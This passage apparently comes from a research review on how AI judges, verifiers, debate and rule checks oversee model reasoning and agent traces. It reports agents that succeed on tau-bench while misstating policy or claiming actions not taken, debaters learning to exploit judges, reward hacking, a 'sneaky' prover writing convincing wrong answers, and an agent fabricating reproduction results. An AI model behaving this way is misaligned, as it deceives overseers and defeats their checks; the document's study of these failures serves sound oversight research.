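Because training on results can reinforce flawed solutions and training on PRM scores can encourage padding, a developer can instead use the PRM only to choose training examples. Ye and colleagues do this with PROF ("process consistency filter"). The model being trained writes more solutions than it needs, and a program sorts them by whether the final answer is correct. PROF then ranks the solutions within each group by the PRM's average step score, with a penalty for those that have only one step or too many. It keeps the highest-scoring correct solutions and either a random selection of wrong ones or the lowest-scoring wrong ones, making the numbers of correct and wrong solutions as equal as possible.

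Suppose the policy writes eight solutions, five of them correct, and training will use four. PROF keeps the two correct solutions with the best steps and two of the three wrong ones. Their rewards still depend only on the final answers, so impressive steps can help a correct solution get into the training set but cannot raise its reward above that of another correct solution.

When PROF discarded the lower-ranked half of the correct solutions, it removed 65.88% of those that Claude had judged flawed. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter is useful but weak. In a set where 26% of correct solutions are flawed, about 18% of those kept would still be flawed. Ye and colleagues report that PROF's gains were almost 2% larger than those of ordinary training with the same computing budget and number of solutions per problem.

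Mang and colleagues made the quality of the reasoning part of the reward. Their Rubric Reward Model scores the whole solution on a graded scale, using a rubric written for that problem, and lowers the score for logical flaws. These rubrics penalise unsupported leaps, whereas the medical rubrics described earlier mostly rewarded answers for what they mentioned.

The main test measured the share of AIME 2024 competition problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. This share was 26.7% with training on outcomes alone and 62.6% with the rubric reward, which also made Miracle Steps 71% less common. When correct answers counted regardless of reasoning, the share rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. So for about a quarter of the problems that the new model answered correctly at least once, none of its attempts combined a correct answer with sound reasoning.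 Because one success in 1,024 attempts is enough, the test also measures what a model can do occasionally, not how reliable a single answer is. Each model produced about 30,000 solutions to assess, so this measure almost certainly relied on an automated judge too.

In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), reasoning models checked maths and code solutions either as a whole, giving an outcome score, or one step at a time, giving a process score. Judges that checked every step accepted fewer wrong answers, with false-positive rates of 3.8% and 3.5%, but rejected more correct ones. An equal mix of the two scores could choose better among finished answers than either score alone.

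### Agents that succeed by breaking rules

An agent can leave the database correct and still give the customer false information. *Beyond Task Completion*, published in March 2026, looked for such cases among the successes of three models on tau-bench, which tests customer service for an airline and a shop. It counted a success only if the agent also followed policy, described the policy accurately, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes, and answered direct questions. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one of these six checks.

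| Model | Success at the shop | Success that also passed all six checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Many of these failures were misstatements rather than forbidden actions. Among airline runs that were counted as successes but failed a check, actions against policy made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. Slightly misstating a refund rule disqualified a run just as issuing an unauthorised refund did, and the researchers acknowledge that a graded penalty would be better.

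GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents being judged, and it had the lowest failure rate. The researchers read all 131 airline cases it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. Reading only flagged cases could not reveal violations that GPT-5 had missed, so it may still have been lenient toward its own work. The researchers also found faults in the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never acted. Some runs also succeeded by accident.

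### Checking a trace against fixed rules

A program can check some rules without an LLM judge. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write the rules in a form of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. "Search before answering" becomes

$$\neg\,\text{answer}\;\;\mathsf{U}\;\;\text{search}$$

which means that no answer appears until there has been a search. The program compares the trace with a weighted list of such rules and computes

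$$\text{compliance} = 1-\frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all the rules}}$$

Suppose an agent's score gives a weight of 2 to searching first, 1 to opening the relevant file, and 1 to using only names in its answer that appear in a tool result. An agent that searches, skips the file and gives a wrong name from the search results scores 0.75, while one that gives the right name from memory scores 0.

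Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of workflow that used simple arithmetic tools and required up to 50 calls. Qwen3-Next-80B scored higher on compliance than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.874 to 0.735) but was correct far less often, in 43.3% of runs compared with 94.4%.

The contrast arises partly because rules about the order and number of calls carry about 73% of the total weight. Exact inputs carry little weight, so that one early arithmetic error does not ruin the whole score. DeepSeek passed 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls, compared with 68.6% for Qwen. Models sometimes sent calls together when the procedure required them one after another. This may do no harm in arithmetic if the inputs are right, but in a hospital or a bank the order itself may matter.

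Compliance and accuracy can improve together. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward that was half compliance, a quarter correctness, and a quarter similarity to a reference trace. On the full benchmark, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and accuracy from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Accuracy also rose from 7.7% to 46.2% on workflow patterns left out of training. Because the reward combined all three, these results do not show how much of the gain came from rewarding compliance.

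How a model reaches an answer can matter even when the answer is right. In another test, models with access to 16 software projects had to say where particular functions or classes were defined. A grounding rule required every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool result. With ordinary instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of runs, but none of those answers satisfied the rule. Across the three models, accuracy fell from 52.0% on the most popular projects to 24.0% on the least popular. The models had probably recalled the popular projects from training, although those projects may also differ from the others in size and complexity. A developer who checked only answers about popular projects would overestimate how well the models handle less popular ones.

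A refusal always satisfies the grounding rule because it contains no names to check. When Gemma-4-31B was instructed to answer only from evidence or refuse, its share of correct, grounded responses rose from 0% to 3.4%, and its share of incorrect, grounded responses rose from 1.6% to 9.7%. Most of the additional grounded responses were refusals, which may be better than guesses but do not answer the question.

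An agent can also satisfy the rule "search before answering" by searching for something irrelevant and then answering from memory. More detailed rules could catch that, but the score still wouldn't measure whether the procedure is right, as Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge. If a hospital's rules leave out a necessary check for contraindications, an agent that skips the check can score 1.

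## Building oversight that checks whether the steps are valid

Fixed rules can't determine whether an agent's search results support its answer, so a judge still has to decide. Developers need to know whether that judge responds to valid steps or only to signs that a procedure was followed, and they can find this out before using it.

### Measuring whether a judge can tell valid from invalid work

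The test starts with pieces of work that experts know to be valid or invalid. Each piece comes in two versions, one with the cue (a citation, say, or a report of a check) and one without it. The judge therefore sees four kinds of work, and the number to compare is its discrimination:

$$\text{discrimination} = P(\text{accept}\mid\text{valid}) - P(\text{accept}\mid\text{invalid})$$

Suppose that without the cue, a judge accepts 85% of valid work and 30% of invalid work. Its discrimination, the difference between those rates, is 55 points. With the cue, it accepts 90% of valid work and 60% of invalid work, so its discrimination falls to 30 points. The developer then tries two repairs on the work with the cue.

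| Invented example | Accepts valid work | Accepts invalid work | Discrimination | Correct verdicts if half the work is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 65% |
| Warning about the cue | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 65% |
| Judge recomputes a key step | 88% | 25% | 63 points | 81.5% |

The warning prevents a third of the false positives, but it also makes the judge reject 20 more valid pieces in every hundred. A test that used only invalid work would miss this second effect. Some warnings in the workplace chats similarly reduced trust in the analyst even when the statistics were valid. Recomputing a step works better because it gives the judge new information.

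Signal detection theory offers another way to separate ability from strictness. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

For a judge, H is the share of invalid work it rejects, F is the share of valid work it rejects, and z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how far apart valid and invalid work look to the judge, and the criterion c measures how much evidence it needs before it rejects. In the example, the warning lowers c from 0.77 to 0.14, so the judge rejects more readily. Whether the warning helped depends on the measure, because d′ falls slightly, from 1.03 to 0.78, while the likelihood ratio of an acceptance rises slightly, from 1.5 to 1.75. Recomputing improves both, raising d′ to 1.85 and the likelihood ratio to 3.5.

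Prompt changes often mainly affect the criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), adding a sentence about how common one answer was moved the criterion by 0.42 on average and d′ by only 0.13.

### A detailed account can make judges too strict

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this test on five judges. Each of 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommended either a restaurant that met them all or one that failed exactly one, and the judge always saw a customer review that revealed the failure. Some recommendations came alone, while others included an account of how the assistant had chosen. In the longest account, the assistant claimed to have re-examined the criterion in question.

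The judges caught more than 99% of the errors with or without an account, and nearly always named the right criterion. But when the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, the judges rejected 39% of the correct recommendations without an account and 60% with a detailed one. The gap between their rejection rates for incorrect and correct recommendations fell from about 60 points to 40.

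Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts changed only the judges' threshold, because d′ stayed between 2.3 and 2.7. But the d′ estimate is fragile because it depends on very few misses, about 4 of 285 errors when the judges saw no account. The practical harm is clearer. If missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation, the detailed account increased the total harm from both kinds of mistake by about half. It would be worth using only if missing an error were 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation.

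Some of the rejections were reasonable, since a judge that reads a complaint about an $80 meal without knowing which restaurant served it has some reason to hold back. The judges mentioned this problem in about 60% of their explanations for wrong rejections. When each review included the restaurant's name, they stopped mentioning it, and wrong rejections after the longest account fell from 96% to 65% in Qwen3-Next-80B and from 58% to 30% in Gemma 3 27B. Even with the names, longer accounts still made the three open-weight judges reject more correct work, while two versions of Claude Opus barely changed. Qwen's confidence didn't help identify its mistakes, because it was 94.4 out of 100 when Qwen wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

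These judges always had the decisive evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how a detailed account affects them when the error is hidden, which is when it could mislead them most.

### Tests that a poor judge can pass

Many tests check only that a judge's verdict stays the same when irrelevant details change. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also checked that verdicts change when they should. Seven judges assessed whether claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims were harmless, such as new formatting or reordered clauses. Others broadened the claim, for instance by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, or made it more certain by deleting a "may".

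The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. Their discrimination, the difference between that 31.9% and the 5.5% of verdicts they changed after harmless edits, was about 26 points. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge that never changes its verdict would be perfect on the harmless edits, and one that always changes it would be perfect on the others. The judges detected a stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some", about 45% of the time, but a deleted hedge only 21% of the time.

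People had to check the test. The model that wrote the edits meant to be harmless had padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Three annotators caught this. Even after a filter removed such phrases, the annotators disagreed too much about the padded sentences, so the researchers left those sentences out of the results.

Agreement with existing labels can also mislead. On five public test sets, a simple predictor using only surface features such as length reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. A judge could score above chance on these sets without assessing the quality they are supposed to measure.

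A judge's consistency also cannot replace known answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for error-free marks, so it gave almost no information about the judge. Comparing the judge's marks with the correct ones showed that it credited 10.4% of the items that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which items to rewrite.

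### What each remedy adds

A judge that rereads the same text gets little new information. Each remedy below gives the judge information that the work's author did not control, or controlled less than the text.

| Remedy | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code or calculation | The actual result | The tests don't cover the fault |
| Check the argument formally | Whether each formal step follows | The formal version differs from the original argument |
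| Retrieve the cited source | What the source says | The source is wrong, or the search finds the wrong passage |
| Change a premise | Whether the conclusion depends on it | The conclusion depends on it in the wrong way |
| Solve the problem again without seeing the first solution | A second answer to compare | Both attempts make the same mistake |

Rerunning code often takes the least work of these checks, but a program can run and still be wrong. In *More with Less* (2026), AI agents translated scientific programs, and a first check compiled each one, ran it and examined its output. A stricter review of 999 translations found 117 that had passed this check but should have failed. Of those, 31 had a placeholder in place of the real calculation, and 25 skipped a verification step. The reviewer was another language model, so these counts are also uncertain.

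Test suites can reject good code over superficial differences. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), training examples chosen by LLM judges that never ran the code were about as useful as those chosen by structured test suites. A program that inspects the finished work directly has an advantage when errors are hard to see. *OpenComputer* gives the example of an agent that types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, a mistake a judge could easily miss in a screenshot.

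Formal tools can check an agent's argument as well as its result. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) proposes translating an agent's written explanation of how a program behaves into formal statements that verification tools can check. The agent still picks out the relevant parts of the program, a task formal tools do poorly. But the guarantee covers only the formal version, so if the translation adds an assumption, the tools may confirm an argument the agent never made.

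Changing a premise tests whether the conclusion depends on it. Suppose a report says a bridge is safe because its heaviest traffic weighs 10 tonnes. If the model still calls the bridge safe when the figure is changed to 40 tonnes, and nothing else in the report explains why, its conclusion did not depend on the stated reason. GPT-5.4's legal analysis of the prisoner's photocopies had this fault, since finding the interference unlawful made no difference to its prediction. The test can expose an irrelevant step, but a step that passes may still be invalid.

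A fresh solution helps because a judge that sees a wrong answer may follow it, as GPT-4 did when it added up the price of the books. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same approach for research: an agent repeats a paper's experiments from its code and methods without seeing the reported numbers, so it can't copy them.

In a trial of the proposal on 15 machine-learning papers, agents that worked from structured versions of the papers met 64.4% of the requirements, weighted by difficulty. A failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence against a paper, because the agent may be at fault. The trial was less strict than the proposal. The instructions omitted the expected numbers, but the agents' files still included the folder where the format stores results. In one of the 15 runs, the agent fabricated results anyway, and a judge caught it.

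### When the second judge shares the first one's mistakes

A stronger judge can still repeat the original mistake. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store their past answers, grade them, and reuse them on similar tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers to factual questions as correct, so an agent that trusts those grades will learn from these mistakes as if they were successes.

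The researchers looked for a second verifier that could correct the grades. They require its scores to track the truth and its errors to be unrelated to the original bias. If r is the agent's own grade, V is the verifier's score and U is the truth, the two errors are

$$b = r - U \qquad \nu = V - U$$

Suppose the agent moves each stored grade part of the way toward the verifier's score. Their proof implies that the largest share of the variation in bias this can remove is

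$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{(1-\beta)^2 + v}$$

where β is the part of the original bias that the verifier repeats, and v is the variance of its other errors divided by the variance of the bias. If v is 1, a verifier that repeats none of the bias can remove half the variation. One that repeats half the bias can remove only a fifth, and one that repeats all of it can remove nothing.

The next table shows the results for 300 of Haiku's stored answers. Before any correction, the grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

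| Verifier | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its errors with the bias | Grades' correlation with truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Verifier that retrieves evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

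GPT-5.4 tracked the truth better than the smaller models, but its errors were still correlated with Haiku's. Averaging the three models did not help, and when they all agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Having Haiku answer again avoided most of the shared bias but added little information. Only the verifier that looked up evidence met both requirements.

The correlations in the third column reflect more than shared mistakes. Each grader's error is its grade minus the same true value, so the errors can correlate even if the graders have nothing else in common. Comparing the grades separately for right and wrong answers would be a cleaner test. Asadolahi and colleagues call independence necessary, but their proof rules out only a verifier that repeats the whole bias or more. A verifier that shares part of the bias can still help a little, as GPT-5.4 did.

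A verifier can be useful without looking up the answer. In a test of an agent that wrote database queries, a program lowered the grade of stored queries that crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, while an agent with no memory scored 52.4%. The gain is modest and comes from only two runs, but the program doesn't require a second judge.

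### Deciding what a program can check

A developer who wants to replace judges with programs first has to know which requirements a program can settle. Code can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is adequate. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models to sort 832 such requirements into those a fixed check can settle and those that need judgment.

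The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases but often disagreed on text from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance. The direction of their mistakes also varied with the text. Of the conditions that needed judgment, GPT-4o labeled only 1% in the regulatory text as ones a program could settle, but 71% in a credit agent's rules. Developers therefore can't rely on any model to be cautious everywhere.

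Requiring all four models to agree worked on the regulatory text, where 97% of the conditions they all called checkable were in fact checkable. But this found only about a fifth of the checkable conditions, so judges would still have to handle the rest. On the credit agent's rules, where the models tended to make the same mistake, 83% of the conditions they all called checkable were.

Rhodes then had a model write a check for each condition and accepted the check if its verdicts matched those of a reference judge. Checks that agreed more closely with the judge on one set of cases also tended to agree more closely on another, but closer agreement did not consistently make the condition more likely to be checkable. The share of checkable conditions varied between 56% and 79%, though it was highest where agreement was perfect. A check can therefore reliably reproduce a judge's verdicts without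 establishing whether the condition is met.

The replacement test accepts a check only if the check reads records that the agent can't write, changes its verdict when the content of those records changes, and keeps it when only the wording does. The test doesn't use the judge's opinion. For example, one rule forbids the agent to record consent that the customer hasn't given. A simple check would read the consent field, but the agent fills in that field, so the check would only confirm the agent's report. Under this test, a judge decides whether the agent followed the rule.

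Of the credit agent's 73 conditions, the new test wrongly accepted three that needed judgment, compared with seven when the models only had to agree. It also replaced only 27% of judge calls, instead of 56%. The share of accepted conditions that were checkable barely improved, from 83% to 85%. The labels for these conditions came from the rule set's own grading method, and the records were invented, so small differences mean little. The test also can't show that a check covers the whole rule. For example, one check covered only one of its rule's three requirements.

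### Computing the grade from the findings

A judge can find a serious fault and still not lower its grade enough. Liu and colleagues measured this with an AI auditor that reviews research packages, which link each claim to the experiments behind it. The auditor lists its findings by severity and scores six qualities from 1 to 5. The researchers planted five faults in each of 23 packages.

| Planted fault | Auditor found it |
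|---|---|
| A claim cites an experiment that doesn't exist | 23 of 23 |
| A claim recommends an approach that the package records as a dead end | 23 of 23 |
| A narrow result becomes a universal claim | 23 of 23 |
| A main claim no longer says what would disprove it | 21 of 23 |
| An experiment supports a claim that doesn't exist | 5 of 23 |

In 22 of the 23 dead-end cases, the auditor called the contradiction critical. The scoring guide requires a 1 or 2 for the affected quality, but the auditor gave it a 3 or 4 every time. In 17 of the 23 cases, it also rounded up the overall average just enough to reach the acceptance threshold.

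Liu and colleagues therefore propose that models produce only the findings and that a program compute the grade from them. The program could, for example, cap the score at 2 whenever there is a critical finding. This would stop a judge from describing a fault but not lowering the grade for it, and anyone could see which finding lowered the grade. The proposal resembles the grouped criteria in rubric training, where one failure voids the credit for related items. A program could also find the most commonly missed fault without any judgment, by looking up every experiment's claim.

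They have not tested the proposal, and a computed grade is only as accurate as the findings it is based on. If the auditor wrongly calls something critical, the program will automatically lower a good paper's grade. Every package in the test had planted faults, so the results don't show how often the auditor raises false alarms. A developer would also need to run the auditor on sound packages and have someone check critical findings before they change a grade.

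### Critics, debates and provers

Another way to help a judge is to add a critic, a second model trained to describe flaws in an answer. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe an early success from 2022, when Saunders and colleagues showed that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries if they were given a model's critiques.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers before a weaker judge. Researchers hope that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it, which would give the honest side an advantage. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate has done better when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see, but results in other settings have been mixed.

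*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains some of the variation in how well debate works. On code and logic tasks, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In two pairings of models, the critic was no better than the judge and debate had no effect. The judges in those pairings also checked much less themselves once a critic was added and treated its objections as testimony, so a critique can become another cue that a judge trusts without checking.

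Removing the rebuttals from the debate made no measurable difference, and one independent critique provided most of the benefit with fewer resources. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but reduced stronger judges' performance by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used only one pair of advising models.

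*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adds that results with AI judges may not carry over to people. In one recent experiment it reviews, training debaters by reinforcement learning with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Debate may therefore reduce the pressure to fool a judge without removing it.

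Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. In a 2024 version, a "helpful" prover was trained to write correct solutions to grade-school maths problems, a "sneaky" one was trained to write convincing wrong ones, and a smaller verifier learned to tell them apart. The explanations became easier to check, but the prover solved somewhat fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) instead leaves the solver unchanged and trains a separate model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. Accuracy did not fall, and the rewritten solutions appeared clearer, but the researchers have yet to measure the improvement with people. Such a rewrite helps only if it preserves the solver's mistakes, because a rewriting model that corrects a bad step would make the solver look more reliable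 than it is.

### Finding errors outside mathematics

Most of these methods have been tested mainly on mathematics and code, where errors are relatively clear. Recchia and colleagues collected solutions in medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar. Experts marked the errors, so a test can distinguish noticing that a solution is wrong from identifying the error. The experts' own performance shows that this can be hard even for them.

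| Material | Accepted if sound | Accepted if flawed | Discrimination | Flawed cases in which the expert named the marked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical questions | 91.9% | 55.6% | 36 points | 34.4% |
| Law, single sentences | 96.4% | 18.4% | 78 points | 58.7% |
| Surgery, single sentences | 91.5% | 10.3% | 81 points | 84.6% |
| Lojban, single sentences | 98.8% | 13.3% | 86 points | 86.7% |

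These figures compare one expert with the reference labels, except in surgery, where three clinicians voted. The researchers picked medical questions that an earlier GPT-4 model mostly got wrong, so its mistakes were probably more plausible than usual. Even so, a clinician who could search the internet accepted more than half of the flawed answers, so human review is not automatically reliable.

Nearly all of the five models tested did better than the clinician on the medical questions, but all did worse than the expert on Lojban. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may have closed the gap on Lojban. Some could tell that a solution was flawed but couldn't say why. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at recognising flawed solutions but much worse at locating the first error.

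The hardest cases were explanations that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. An expert named the same flaw as the reference in only 26.4% of these, compared with 59.6% of explanations with a wrong verdict. A right conclusion seems to make bad reasoning harder for both people and models to spot, though the low agreement also suggests that experts sometimes disagreed about what counted as the flaw.

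### Where no independent check exists

Some questions can't be fully settled by computing a result or consulting a source, but often part of the question can. In one of Rhodes's examples, a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check whether the firm met the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict was material takes judgment. If the two are checked separately, a disclosure can't get credit for being complete just because it was prompt.

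When checking a step requires judgment, a developer can still test the judge on cases where the answer is known. One way to create these cases is to plant errors in otherwise sound work, as long as the test also includes work without errors. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the judge will probably be no better at telling sound work from flawed work in practice than it is on the test.

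How much to rely on the judge then depends on what its mistakes cost. Asadolahi and colleagues show that acting on a judge's flags is worthwhile only if the share of flags that are right exceeds

$$\frac{h}{g+h}$$

where g is the gain from acting on a right flag and h is the loss from acting on a wrong one. If sending back good work costs three times as much as catching a fault saves, more than 75% of the flags must be right. If catching a fault saves three times as much as a false alarm costs, a judge whose flags are right only 30% of the time is still useful. A weak judge can therefore be good enough to decide which work a person should read first, and not good enough to reject work by itself.

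The record should show when nobody has checked a claim. If checking a claim would exceed the computing budget, Liu and colleagues' review system marks it "unverified" instead of passing or failing it. Offering a judge this option may not be enough, since most of the judges in the test of internet standards rarely or never used a similar one. A program can apply the label more reliably because it can detect whether a check ran.
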